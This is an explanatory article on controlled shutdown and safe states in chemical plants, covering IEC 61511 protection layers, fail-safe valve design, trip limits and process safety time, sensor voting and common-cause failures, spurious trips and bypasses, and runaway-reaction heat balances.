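# Controlled shutdown as the fallback for automated control of chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and what it costs

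## What is a safe state, and why do plants fall back to one?

Controlled shutdown means stopping an industrial process in planned steps while keeping heat, pressure and material under control. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors rely on it as a fallback. Automatic controllers keep these plants within set limits most of the time. When a controller fails, or the process drifts further than the controller can correct, separate equipment moves the plant to a safe state, a condition that engineers have analysed beforehand and judged safe. Shutting down halts production and sometimes damages equipment, and in some plants stopping too quickly is itself dangerous. Anyone who wants an AI system to run a plant, and wants to be able to switch it off, faces the same problem.

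A chemical plant might react two liquids in a steel tank, which gives off heat. A pump slowly feeds in one of the liquids through a gas-fired heater, which warms it enough for the reaction to start. Cold water flows through a jacket around the tank to carry heat away, and a stirrer keeps the liquid moving so that the heat reaches the wall. A controller measures the temperature and adjusts the water valve. The reaction speeds up as the liquid gets hotter, so if the water removes heat more slowly than the reaction produces it, the tank warms and the reaction produces heat even faster. Chemical engineers call this a runaway reaction.

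If the controller fails, it is better to stop the feed, turn off the heater, and keep the water and the stirrer running until the reaction has used up what is in the tank than to freeze the controller's outputs or cut all power. This plan is almost entirely about the process rather than the controller. If the outputs freeze, every valve stays where it was, and the tank may run for an hour without trouble or may start to heat up the next time the water supply gets a little warmer. Cutting power to the whole installation stops the feed, but it also stops the stirrer and the water pump, so whatever has not yet reacted goes on reacting with nothing to carry off the heat.

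### The layers around the tank

A real plant would have several layers of protection besides the controller. The controller belongs to the basic control system, the ordinary automation that keeps the tank at its operating point. That system usually raises the alarms too. At some temperature above normal, a light flashes and an operator has a few minutes to find the cause. If the temperature keeps rising, a protection system with its own thermometer, logic and valves shuts off the feed and the fuel. If pressure still builds up, a relief valve on top of the tank opens. It needs no electricity because the pressure itself lifts the valve against a spring. A wall around the tank catches whatever escapes, and the last layer is an emergency plan.

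Engineers call each of these a protection layer. The main standard for protection systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), an unaltered reprint of the standard's 2003 edition, defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. Its examples include non-electronic measures such as the size of the vessel, since a smaller tank holds less hazardous material, and the emergency plan. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the amended text of the second edition, states that inherently safe process design, such as using a smaller tank, is the best way to achieve safety in most situations, with protective systems to deal with the remaining risk.

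Independence is the hardest part of that definition to meet. If the basic control system caused the trouble, an alarm from the same computer is poor protection against it. The standard's second edition therefore limits how much risk reduction a plant may credit to that system, according to the consultancy Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017). A plant that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk from a layer in the basic control system must design and manage that system to the full standard. Otherwise, it may count one such layer against an event the control system caused and two against an event that began elsewhere. Each layer must be separate from the others and from the original fault. A hot backup controller, which runs alongside the main one and is ready to take over, does not count as independent of it because one cause can disable both.

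### What the definition covers

The 2003 edition defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", and safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". These definitions are nearly circular, but they establish that a safe state is a state of the process, not of the controller. If a computer shuts itself down while the tank heats up, the process has not reached a safe state. In practical terms, a safe state is a condition of the process in which the hazard in question is prevented and can be kept from occurring.

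IEC replaced the 2003 text in 2016 and amended the new one in 2017. That version was still part 1 of the series in the pack that IEC (2026) issued in February, but IEC (2016) had promised to keep the text unchanged only until 2026, so it may be revised soon. The new edition kept the concept of a safe state. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) sets out requirements for a system that people can trust "to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process", where the older scope had "place and/or maintain the process in a safe state". Primatech's list of new and altered definitions includes hazardous event, risk and common cause failure, but not safe state. The list is selective, so this is weak evidence that the wording stayed the same. The definition of a safety function is stronger evidence of continuity. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee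 for this standard since 1994, reads out the current definition, which says a safety function is meant to achieve or maintain a safe state "with respect to a specific hazardous event". The 2003 edition had the same condition.

Neither edition covers nuclear power. IEC (2026) has a separate standard for the instrumentation and control of nuclear plants, IEC 61513, now in its third edition.

A state is safe only with respect to a specific hazard. Opening a relief valve keeps the tank from bursting, but if the vapour is poisonous, it endangers people downwind, and the plant needs another function, perhaps a scrubber on the vent line, to protect them. IEC likewise counts a failure as dangerous only with regard to a given safety function. A water valve stuck open doesn't endanger a function that needs full cooling, but it would be a serious danger if the hazard were that the jacket might flood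 something below it. So a statement that a plant "goes to its safe state" is incomplete unless the hazard is specified, and a plant with several hazards may need several safe states that partly conflict.

A note to the 2003 definition adds that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. The tank, for example, is safe from runaway once the feed is shut and the water is on, but it is still hot and under pressure. After the reaction has died down, it is only hot, and people can drain it and open the lid only after it has cooled. *What is Safe state*, an entry on the engineering forum Instrumentation Tools, concludes that the description of a safe state has to include both the end point and the actions that lead to it, such as a sequential shutdown.

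The other complication is that some safe states last only while the process is under continuous control, which may be needed briefly or indefinitely. Production can usually stop, but control of heat, pressure or level has to continue. The tank, for example, needs water and stirring until the reaction is spent. The best-known case is a shut-down nuclear reactor, whose fuel keeps producing decay heat after the chain reaction has ended. Such continuous protection is unusual in chemical plants, where most protective systems stay idle until needed, act once, and leave the process in a state that doesn't need continuous control. The 2003 edition describes instrumented systems that must control continuously to prevent a hazard as rare in the process industries, and as special cases that need individual design.

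According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the process should stay in the safe state until an operator intervenes. A temperature that has fallen back to normal shows only that the trip worked, and the original fault may still be there. But Kenexis allows an exception for equipment that would create a new hazard if it stayed in its safe position for a long time. An automatic reset may be the better choice for that equipment.

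### Four things that "stop" can mean

Much confusion about shutdown comes from the word "stop", which people use for at least four different actions.

| Action | What happens in the tank | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the controller | Valves freeze or move to the positions their springs give them; the reaction carries on | Everything except the controller |
| Hold the process | The feed slows or pauses, and the temperature stays at a chosen value | Cooling, stirring and a controller of some kind |
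| Shut down in order | The feed stops and the heater goes out; cooling continues until the reaction is spent, and draining follows | Cooling and stirring, each until its step is complete |
| Trip | The protection system closes feed and fuel and opens the water, within seconds | The protection system and its valves, and cooling afterwards |

These actions often follow one another. A trip carries out the urgent part of the tank's shutdown, and operators then complete the remaining steps in order. Switching off the controller can also cause a trip if the designers have arranged for it. They usually do this with a watchdog, a hardware timer that the control program has to reset at short intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and the watchdog cuts the power to a group of outputs, so the valves move to their safe positions. Without such an arrangement, switching off the controller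 does not ensure that the process reaches a safe state.

Machine builders make a similar distinction. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power from the machine's motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to rest, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. Cutting the power immediately can be the slower way to stop. A heavy centrifuge may coast for minutes if its power is cut at full speed, whereas the drive can brake it much sooner if the power stays on. Safe Torque Off, which Schneider Electric lists among the safe stop functions of motor drives, removes the power that produces torque but does no braking, so a hoist with a load on the hook also needs a mechanical brake.

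The comparison with process plants is limited because a stopped centrifuge is close to harmless, while the tank is still full of reacting liquid after it stops. A category 0 stop on the tank's water pump would cut off its cooling. Even a trip, the fastest of the four actions, closes some valves, opens others, and leaves the cooling on rather than removing power from everything.

### Which way should a valve fail?

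Designers can build part of the fallback into the hardware, so that it works even without a command. When power or signal is lost, the fuel valve on the tank's heater should close and the cooling-water valve should open.

Compressed air pushes a piston against a spring. On the fuel valve, the air holds the valve open and the spring closes it. On the water valve the spring is reversed, so the air holds the valve shut or part-open and the spring opens it fully. A small electrically operated valve, called a solenoid valve, lets air through to the piston while it has current. When the current stops, it vents the piston to the atmosphere and the spring moves the main valve. A broken wire, a dead power supply, a burst air line and a deliberate trip therefore all let the spring move the valve. Engineers call this design de-energise to trip.

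Such a valve is usually called "fail-safe", a term Marszal dislikes. A valve can fail in more than one way. If the spring shuts the fuel valve when nobody wanted it shut, the failure is safe, but this spurious trip interrupts production. If grit in its seat holds the valve open when the protection system releases the air, the failure is dangerous. The spring therefore sets a preferred position for when energy is lost, but doesn't guarantee that the valve will reach it. The water valve also needs a supply of water to cool anything. If the same power cut stops the pump, the designer needs a raised tank or a pump with its own engine.

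De-energising to trip is common but not universally required. Marszal knows of whole facilities in which every protective device works this way. However, IEC asks the designer to specify for each safety function whether it energises or de-energises to trip, and he takes this to mean that either is acceptable. His counterexample is the hydrocracker, a refinery reactor that breaks down heavy oil. If its reaction starts to run away, a depressuring valve opens and sends the contents to the flare. Opening the valve damages equipment and burns a great deal of flammable material, so designers usually do not want a leaking air line to open it. They use a spring to hold the valve closed, which is the dangerous position, and air to open it.

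The solenoid valve on the same line often does the opposite and admits air when it loses current, so the reactor depressurises on loss of electricity but not on loss of air. This is why Marszal thinks the choice should be made for each component, and calls the standard's function-by-function approach flatly wrong. An energise-to-trip design also needs a way to detect a broken circuit, which no longer causes a shutdown. Operators need an alarm if the electricity or air that the trip depends on is lost, and a backup supply is worth considering.

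### Why fall back at all?

Where they can, plants diagnose each fault and apply the right remedy, but no list of possible faults is ever complete. Residue can coat a thermometer and make it read low, a delivery of feed can arrive at twice the usual strength, someone can leave a water valve shut after maintenance, or a software change can swap two units. All four of these faults can make a tank too hot.

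The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 distinguishes two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures come from wear and ageing. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across many parts is predictable, so engineers can quantify it. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, installation, operation or software. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, nobody can quantify these statistically because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

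A plant has far fewer safe states than possible faults, and engineers can study the safe states before the plant runs. For the tank, they can calculate how hot it can get with the feed shut, the water fully on, and as much unreacted liquid inside as the procedure allows. That one calculation covers every cause of overheating that leaves the protective thermometer and valves working. Technicians can also test the valves, which they cannot do with a fault that nobody has thought of. I think the main reason for the fallback is that engineers can answer a few specific questions instead of having to diagnose an open-ended range of faults.

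The calculation assumes that the protective equipment still works and that the engineers considered the right hazards. Either assumption can be wrong. The residue that coated the first thermometer may also have coated the second. The 2003 edition lists human error in the safety requirements among its examples of systematic failure. If nobody noticed that full cooling makes this mixture set solid around the stirrer, the protection system will work as designed and put the tank into a state that no one has analysed.

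## How does a protection system decide when to stop a plant?

Engineers make most of the decision to stop a plant in advance, when they choose what to measure, which limits trigger a shutdown and how many sensors must agree. During operation, the protection system compares measurements with those limits and stops the plant when enough sensors show that a measurement has crossed its limit.

### One trip, from sensor to valve

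The protection system on the heated tank has its own thermometer in a thermowell, a closed metal pocket that keeps the reacting liquid away from the sensor. A transmitter turns the reading into a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The scale starts at 4 so that a broken wire, which carries no current, is not mistaken for a cold tank. Engineers call this a live zero, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text of IEC 61511 gives it as an example of inherent fail-safe behaviour.

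A logic solver, usually a small dedicated computer, compares the current with the trip limit several times a second. If the current exceeds the limit, the solver cuts the power to the solenoid valves, and the springs move the main valves to their safe positions. An operator can do the same by hand. The 2003 edition requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the logic solver, unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise.

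Each of these steps takes time, and the tank keeps heating up in the meantime.

### How much time does the process allow?

Process safety time is the interval between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the protection system did nothing. For the tank, it might start when the water supply fails and end when the vessel bursts. According to Primatech, the second edition of IEC 61511 added a definition of the term. The standard describes it as a property of the process only, so a faster valve doesn't lengthen it. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the equipment users' association EEMUA, adds that the protection system should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions.

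Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, divides this interval into the time the process takes to reach the trip limit and the time left after that. The sensor, logic solver and valve must all respond within the time left, and the logic solver is rarely the slowest of the three. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), which includes Gould's article, lists typical response times. A thermometer in a thermowell takes 5 to 40 seconds to register a change, because the heat has to pass through the metal first. An air-driven shutdown valve takes half a second to a second for each inch of its diameter, and a hydraulic one takes about twice as long.

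The process also has a lag of its own. After the valves have moved, the liquid already in the tank goes on reacting, and the cold water needs a while to take effect. Suppose that above 120°C the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can ever remove it. The thermometer, logic and valves need one minute between them, and the temperature goes on rising for up to four minutes after that. If the fastest credible rise is 4°C a minute, the tank can gain 20°C between crossing the limit and starting to cool. The trip limit can then be no higher than 100°C, or 97°C if the thermometer may read 3°C low. In general:

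trip limit ≤ hazardous temperature − fastest rise × (sensor delay + logic delay + valve travel + process lag) − measurement error

The limit also has to be above the temperatures the tank reaches in normal running, or the system will trip the plant for no reason. If normal swings reach 90°C, the designer has 7°C to work with, and an alarm has to be set within that range too. Sometimes there is no gap, and the designer needs a faster sensor or valve, or a change to the process, such as a slower feed.

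Gould's example is a steam system at a British refinery, and the times come from a simulation engineers ran during design. Stations in the system lower the steam's pressure and spray in water to cool it to 230°C. The steam then enters older pipework with a design temperature of 280°C. If the spray fails, a trip has to close the station's inlet valve before the pipe wall reaches 280°C. An unnecessary trip would also do harm, because losing steam could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns across the refinery.

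The spray draws on a high-pressure and a medium-pressure water supply. In the simulation, when only the high-pressure supply fails, the steam passes 280°C after 44 seconds, but the pipe wall takes 6 minutes and 56 seconds to get that hot. The control system might correct the fault in that time by increasing the other spray. When both supplies fail, the wall reaches 280°C in 5 minutes and 6 seconds.

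The design therefore has two trip limits. At 280°C a timer starts, and the station trips if the steam is still too hot five minutes later. At 400°C it trips at once. The engineers chose 400°C because the steam levels off at 393°C when only the high-pressure supply fails, so this milder fault doesn't trigger the immediate trip. A higher limit would leave too little time after a total failure. The simulated times in PTQ leave 1 minute and 19 seconds for the immediate trip and 1 minute and 12 seconds for the delayed one.

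In the PTQ article, Gould estimates that the equipment needs 15 to 60 seconds, mostly for the thermowell and the 18-inch valve. He expects the margin to be enough but leaves the detailed calculation to an instrument engineer. If the equipment takes the full 60 seconds, the delayed trip leaves a margin of 12 seconds, which a valve that has stiffened with age could use up. Chevron's *Process Safety Time* (2026), a set of slides on the company's method, lists underestimated response delays and outdated assumptions among the risks. Chevron's engineers compare the available time with the response time for each scenario and mark it as a pass or a fail. Scenarios that fail require further protective measures.

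### When is stopping worth the cost?

A limit with a comfortable margin will sometimes stop a plant that would have recovered. The simplest way to judge whether that is worthwhile is to compare expected costs. Let p be the chance that a signal shows a real hazard, L the loss that stopping would avoid, and C the full cost of stopping, including lost production, damaged equipment and the risk of the restart. The plant should stop when

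p × L > C

If stopping costs 5 million dollars and the accident would cost 500 million, stopping has the lower expected cost when the probability that the signal is real exceeds 1 percent. An operator who is 98 percent sure that the signal is false should still stop the plant, because the remaining 2 percent chance is above that threshold.

The value of p depends on how often real and false signals occur. Suppose the tank overheats dangerously once in a hundred years, and its only thermometer gives a false high reading once in ten years. Over a century, the operators would see one real trip and ten false ones, so p is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. That is well above the threshold, even though most of the trips are false.

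This is ordinary expected-cost reasoning. Designers can use it to see how cautious a limit should be, but a logic solver doesn't calculate it while the plant runs. It also leaves out several things that matter in practice.

The inequality treats the choice as stop now or never, but operators can often wait for another reading. Gould's five-minute timer makes use of this. Waiting is reasonable as long as enough time remains to stop afterwards, so the choice depends on the process safety time as well as on p.

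The inequality also applies only if stopping would prevent the damage counted in L. If stopping would prevent only half the damage, L has to be that half. C is hard to estimate when one trip can cause others, as it might at Gould's refinery.

The most serious omission from a sum in dollars is who bears the losses. The company bears most of C, while workers and neighbours may bear much of L, and some of them may be killed. Safety engineers therefore usually start from a level of risk they consider tolerable. Kenexis' *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2017) describes the protection system as one of the safeguards that reduce the risk to that level. Expected cost can help engineers choose between designs that meet it, but it's a poor reason to accept a design that doesn't.

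### Why use more than one sensor?

A single thermometer can stick at a normal reading, which nobody notices until a technician tests it or the tank overheats. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. The thermometer can also read high when nothing is wrong and stop the plant. Adding sensors helps with one problem or the other, depending on how many must agree before the plant shuts down. Engineers write this rule as a vote, so 2oo3 means that two out of three sensors must agree.

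Let D be the rate of dangerous undetected failures in each sensor, and T the time between tests. If every test restores the sensor to working order, the chance that it has failed by time t after a test is about D × t. This chance grows from zero just after one test to about DT just before the next, so its average, called the probability of failure on demand, is about DT/2.

With 1oo2 voting, either sensor can trip the plant, so the function is lost only if both have failed. The probability of this at time t is (Dt)², which averages (DT)²/3. Squaring the single-sensor average would give (DT)²/4, which is too low because the two sensors' failure probabilities peak together, just before the test. With 2oo2, both sensors must signal a trip, so either failure disables the function and the average probability is DT, twice that of a single sensor. With 2oo3, any two failures disable the function.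 There are three possible pairs, each with an average of (DT)²/3, so the total is (DT)². *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives the same four results.

To estimate the rate of spurious trips, let S be the rate at which each sensor gives a false high reading, and R the time it takes to notice and repair the fault. A single sensor trips the plant at rate S. Two sensors in 1oo2 trip it at rate 2S, because either can trip it alone. In 2oo2, one of the two sensors fails first, at rate 2S, and the other must fail before the repair is finished, which has a chance of about SR, so the trip rate is 2S²R. In 2oo3, any of the three can fail first and either of the remaining two can follow, which gives 3S × 2SR, or 6S²R.

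Suppose D is 0.02 a year, S is 0.1 a year, the sensors are tested once a year, and repair takes 24 hours, or 1/365 of a year.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Value | Spurious trips per year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | DT/2 | 0.01 | S | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |
| 1oo2 | (DT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2S | 0.2 (one in 5 years) |
| 2oo2 | DT | 0.02 | 2S²R | 0.000055 (one in 18,000 years) |
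| 2oo3 | (DT)² | 0.0004 | 6S²R | 0.00016 (one in 6,000 years) |

The 1oo2 arrangement is 75 times less likely than a single sensor to miss a real hazard, but it doubles the spurious trips. The 2oo2 arrangement almost eliminates spurious trips but misses twice as many hazards as a single sensor. The 2oo3 arrangement still works when one sensor fails, whether that sensor misses a hazard or raises a false alarm, which is the usual reason for paying for a third sensor. Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh (2021), in *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt to Achieve Improvements In Plant*, recommend 2oo3 for a typical oil facility where one faulty level transmitter would shut down the whole plant for three hours. By their estimate, the extra transmitters pay for themselves even at a small site.

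The spurious-trip formulas agree with the general formula that Ye (2020) derives for any number of sensors in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. They also agree with the one in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, which draws on their peer-reviewed article. Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Ye points out an error in a technical report by the American standards body ISA, for the case where any two of four sensors can trip the plant. Avoiding a spurious trip then requires that at least three of the four give no false signal, which the report's formula doesn't reflect.

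These results depend heavily on quick repair and on counting only the sensors. If nobody fixes a thermometer that reads high, a 2oo3 group will trip on the next false high reading from either of the other two, which happens every five years on average. The logic solver and valves can also fail, and their failure probabilities add to that of the sensors because the function needs all three parts. If the tank has a single feed valve with the same failure rate as a thermometer, replacing one thermometer with three lowers the combined probability of failure from 0.02 to about 0.01, nearly all of which comes from the valve.

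For this reason, designers often apply voting to the valves too. In Ye's example, three pressure transmitters vote 2oo3, and a single logic solver then closes two valves in the same pipe. Either valve can stop the flow, so the shutdown still works if one sticks open. But either can also close by mistake and stop the plant, so the second valve doubles the rate of spurious trips caused by the valves.

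### Failures that affect every sensor at once

The figures in the table also assume that sensors fail independently, so one spurious trip in 6,000 years is not believable for any real plant. Three thermometers in the same tank can collect the same residue, and one technician can set all three wrongly. Primatech gives the second edition's definition of such a common-cause failure as a single event that makes different devices fail at the same time, without any of the failures causing the others.

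Engineers usually allow for this by assuming that a fixed share of failures, called beta (β), hits every sensor in the group. Voting cannot correct these failures, so they act like failures of one extra component that the whole group depends on. For 2oo3, the probability of failure on demand becomes ((1 − β)DT)² + βDT/2, and the spurious trip rate becomes 6(1 − β)²S²R + βS. The table below shows how the results change when β is 5 percent. Its last two columns use the earlier example, with one real hazard per century, a loss of 500 million dollars and a stopping cost of 5 million.

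| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per year | Expected yearly loss from missed hazards | Expected yearly cost of spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00062 | 0.2 | $3,100 | $1,000,000 |
| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 0.0050 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00086 | 0.0051 | $4,300 | $26,000 |

A beta of 5 percent means that a twentieth of a sensor's failures are shared with the others. At that level, the advantage of 1oo2 over a single sensor in catching real hazards falls from 75-fold to 16-fold, and that of 2oo3 from 25-fold to 12-fold. The 2oo3 group trips spuriously about once in 190 years instead of once in 6,000. Adding more identical sensors would barely help, because the shared failures alone prevent any group from being more than about 20 times better than one sensor. Common causes hardly matter where a single failure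 is enough to cause the problem, as with spurious trips in 1oo2, so those figures in the table do not change.

The cost columns show why 2oo3 is so attractive, but cost should not be the only test. 2oo2 has a much lower total cost than either the single sensor or 1oo2, yet it would miss twice as many real hazards as the single sensor and more than thirty times as many as 1oo2. Its total cost is low because spurious trips are frequent and accidents are rare, but that does not make the people near the tank any safer.

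The right value for beta is uncertain. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of failure reports from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, notes that few people outside nuclear power have examined field experience systematically. Lundteigen and Rausand use 10 percent in one example, and common causes then account for about 87 percent of a 2oo3 group's probability of failure on demand. They also warn that dangerous and spurious failures may need different values. For example, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

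Even the simple beta model may underestimate how often a 2oo3 arrangement fails. It assumes that a shared cause disables all three sensors, but in practice it may disable any two, which is enough to defeat the vote. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains how the Norwegian PDS method corrects for this by multiplying the common-cause term by a factor that depends on the voting. For 2oo3 the factor is 2. In the tank example, that raises the probability of failure on demand to about 0.0014 and the spurious trip rate to one in a hundred years.

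A designer can also reduce the common causes themselves. IEC 61511 calls for an assessment of how diverse and physically separate the protection layers are, and the same ideas apply within a group of sensors. Putting the thermometers at different points in the tank, or replacing one with a pressure sensor, makes it less likely that one event will disable them all. The 2003 edition also sets a minimum number of faults that the hardware must tolerate, however high its calculated reliability. The stated reason is that the design rests on many assumptions and the failure rates are uncertain.

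### Why are spurious trips a safety problem?

Engineers classify the fault behind a spurious trip as a safe failure. Ye thinks this is why many of them focus on the probability of failure on demand and overlook the spurious trip rate. But frequent spurious trips can make a plant more dangerous, mainly because of how people respond to them.

Operators stop trusting a function that trips many times for no reason, and may bypass it, which means disabling it while the plant keeps running. Bypasses have legitimate uses, such as testing a sensor without stopping production, but they are easy to leave in place. Ye gives the loss of trust as the first reason to limit spurious trips. The Kenexis handbook's review of past accidents lists bypassing and defeating safety-critical systems as a significant contributor. Neither source measures how many bypasses began with spurious trips, so the link is a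 plausible engineering judgement.

A short bypass can greatly reduce a protection function's reliability. A probability of failure on demand of 0.00086 is equivalent to the function being out of action for about seven and a half hours a year. Bypassing the tank's three thermometers for one week adds 0.019 to the year's average, which makes the function less reliable than a single thermometer that is never bypassed. Lundteigen and Rausand give a similar example with two sensors in 1oo2. If technicians disconnect both for a month whenever one needs repair, the time without protection contributes 57 times as much to the probability of failure on demand as hidden faults do.

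The operators' distrust is understandable, because ten out of eleven trips with the single thermometer are spurious. Under the inequality, stopping is still the right choice, since ignoring the real one would cost 500 million dollars, but nobody learns that from experience until it happens. With 2oo3 voting and a 5 percent common-cause share, about two trips in three are real. The additional sensors therefore make the trip more reliable and give operators better grounds for believing it.

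Each spurious trip also leads to a restart, when people have to intervene by hand and can make mistakes. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) point out in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* that the stop itself adds stress to equipment. A valve that closes by mistake can also create a new hazard upstream. Ansari and colleagues trace one such case through their oil facility. A false high-level reading closes the gas outlet from a separator, a vessel that splits well fluid into oil, gas and water. Pressure builds up until another trip closes the separator's inlet. Liquid then rises in the vessel upstream until a third trip shuts off the flow into the plant. The false reading has made two real safety actions necessary, and either could have failed.

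Voting cannot prevent every spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand mention flame detectors that respond to reflected sunlight or nearby welding. Three detectors facing the same welder may all signal a flame even though all three are working as designed.

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires a safety specification to state the maximum allowable spurious trip rate, and Ye quotes the current edition as requiring a maximum for each safety function. The specification must also state the rules for bypasses, including how operators will clear them. The standard gives no formula for calculating the rate and leaves the choice of a maximum to the plant.

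Suppose the tank's specification limits its sensors to a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 and one spurious trip in 50 years. Under the simple beta model, 2oo3 is the only one of the four arrangements that meets both limits. With the PDS correction, its probability of failure on demand rises to 0.0014, so none of the four meets both. Testing the thermometers every six months instead of every year would reduce this to about 0.0006, as long as nobody leaves them bypassed after the test.

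## How is a chemical process brought to a safe stop?

Closing the feed valve takes seconds, but it leaves the tank full of hot liquid, some of which has not yet reacted. The tank may also be under pressure, and pipes connect it to equipment that is still running. The rest of the shutdown has to deal with all of this. Leftover heat alone can cause trouble. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, warns that the insulation on a powder dryer can keep it hot long after shutdown, so powder left inside may start to decompose.

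### The heat balance of the tank

Whether the tank warms or cools depends on a simple balance:

heat gained by the contents = heat from the reaction + heat from stirring − heat removed by the jacket − heat used to warm the feed

In symbols, for each unit of time:

V × c × dT/dt = Q + P − U × A × (T − Tw) − F × c × (T − Tf)

V is the volume of liquid and c is its heat capacity per litre, so V × c is the heat needed to warm the whole tank by one degree. T is the tank's temperature and dT/dt is how fast it changes. Q is the heat from the reaction and P is the heat from the stirrer. The jacket term grows with the wall's area A, how easily heat passes through the wall (U), and the temperature difference between the tank and the jacket water, which is at Tw. F is the feed rate and Tf is the feed's temperature.

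When the feed stops, it no longer heats or cools the tank. If the feed was cooler than the tank, the tank loses a little cooling, but the heat released by the reaction also starts to fall as the reactants run out.

The heat produced by the reaction, Q, rises exponentially with temperature, while the heat removed by the jacket rises only linearly, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a review of runaway accidents. This is why, above 120°C in the earlier example, the jacket could not remove heat as fast as the reaction produced it. If the stirrer fails, U drops because the liquid in the middle no longer reaches the wall. If the cooling water fails, the jacket removes almost no heat, and a large tank has too little surface for its volume to lose much heat any other way. An article in Industria Química compares such a tank to a perfectly insulated flask, which engineers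 would call adiabatic because it exchanges no heat with its surroundings.

### How hot can the tank get?

Accumulation is the share of the batch's reactants that is in the tank but has not yet reacted. The adiabatic temperature rise is how much the liquid would warm if all the reactants reacted and no heat escaped. If the reaction can release 200 kJ per litre, and each litre takes 2 kJ to warm by one kelvin, the rise is 200 / 2 = 100 K. With X for accumulation, the highest temperature the reaction can cause is:

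peak temperature = temperature when the feed stops + X × adiabatic temperature rise

Suppose the tank runs at 80°C and the product begins to decompose at 150°C. If cooling fails completely at full accumulation, the temperature peaks at 180°C and the product decomposes. At 30 percent accumulation, the peak is only 110°C and the tank survives. The peak stays below 150°C as long as accumulation is below 70 percent.

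Decomposition releases more heat, and often gas. Stoessel's (2020) lecture on assessing runaway hazards, *Thermal Process Safety*, describes a reaction in acetone at 40°C with an adiabatic temperature rise of 135 K. If 30 percent of the reactant has accumulated unreacted, the temperature peaks at 81°C. Decomposition would add another 89 K, but this is unlikely because the mixture is stable enough at 81°C. In his second example, a reaction run at 30°C can heat itself to 200°C, and the decomposition that follows could raise the temperature to 626°C.

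A fixed onset temperature such as 150°C is a simplification because decomposition also happens slowly at lower temperatures. Etchells, in *The Protection of Reactors Containing Exothermic Reactions*, warns against assuming that a full-size plant will show the same onset as a small laboratory sample. Stoessel instead judges the likelihood of a runaway by how long the material would take to reach its fastest rate of decomposition if no heat escaped. He rates a runaway as unlikely if this would take 24 hours or more, since people have time to intervene, and as likely if it would take 8 hours or less.

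The peak also depends on how quickly the feed stops and how hot the tank already is. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* defines the maximum temperature of the main reaction on the condition that the feed stops immediately. If the tank receives its feed evenly over two hours, each minute of delay adds about 0.8 K to the peak. If 30 percent is still unreacted when the tank reaches the 97°C trip limit from the earlier example, the peak without any cooling is 127°C. Above 120°C the jacket can't stop the temperature from rising, but the reaction runs out of material before decomposition begins. With 60 percent unreacted, the peak would be 157°C, and the tank would depend on its cooling.

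### Feed, stirring and cooling

Etchells, an inspector at HSE, distinguishes preventive measures, which keep a runaway reaction from starting, from protective measures, which limit the damage once it has started. Stopping the feed while stirring and cooling continue is mostly preventive. Quenching, depressurising and dumping are usually backups in case prevention fails, and they cost more, so designers normally place them later in the shutdown sequence.

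| Action | Power | Time | Room for material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the feed | None, if a spring closes the valve | Seconds | Upstream, for feed that keeps arriving |
| Keep stirring and cooling | Stirrer motor and water pump | Until the reaction is spent | None |
| Add a quench or inhibitor | A pump or stored gas pressure, and usually the stirrer | Minutes at most, before the reaction gets too fast | Free space in the tank |
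| Depressurise | Little, apart from what the valve needs | Minutes | A condenser, scrubber or flare, and a catch tank |
| Dump the contents | None, if they drain by gravity | Minutes | A second tank that can hold everything |

Stopping the feed is the safest of these actions, but if two feeds react with each other and only one valve closes, the other liquid keeps flowing in and the mixture drifts away from the recipe. Stoessel recommends redundant feed valves, and an orifice or a metering pump to limit the feed rate so that reactants can't accumulate quickly. He also recommends having the feed stop automatically if the stirrer stops. Otherwise reactants can collect in separate layers, and restarting the stirrer would mix them all at once.

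His feed interlock also responds to temperatures that are too low, because cooling can increase the danger while the feed is still running. In *Thermally Safe Operation of a Semibatch Reactor for Liquid-Liquid Reactions*, Steensma and Westerterp (1991) found that overcooling a reaction between two liquids that don't mix lets reactant accumulate, which may eventually lead to a runaway. For slow reactions, Westerterp found that even slight overcooling can do this. If the water valve on the example tank opens fully by mistake and the temperature falls to 50°C, the reaction almost stops. If the feed still continues to the end, the accumulation is close to 100 percent. The temperature looks safe, but an operator who warms the tank back to 80°C recreates the case with a 180°C peak. The feed therefore has to stop before or together with the move to full cooling.

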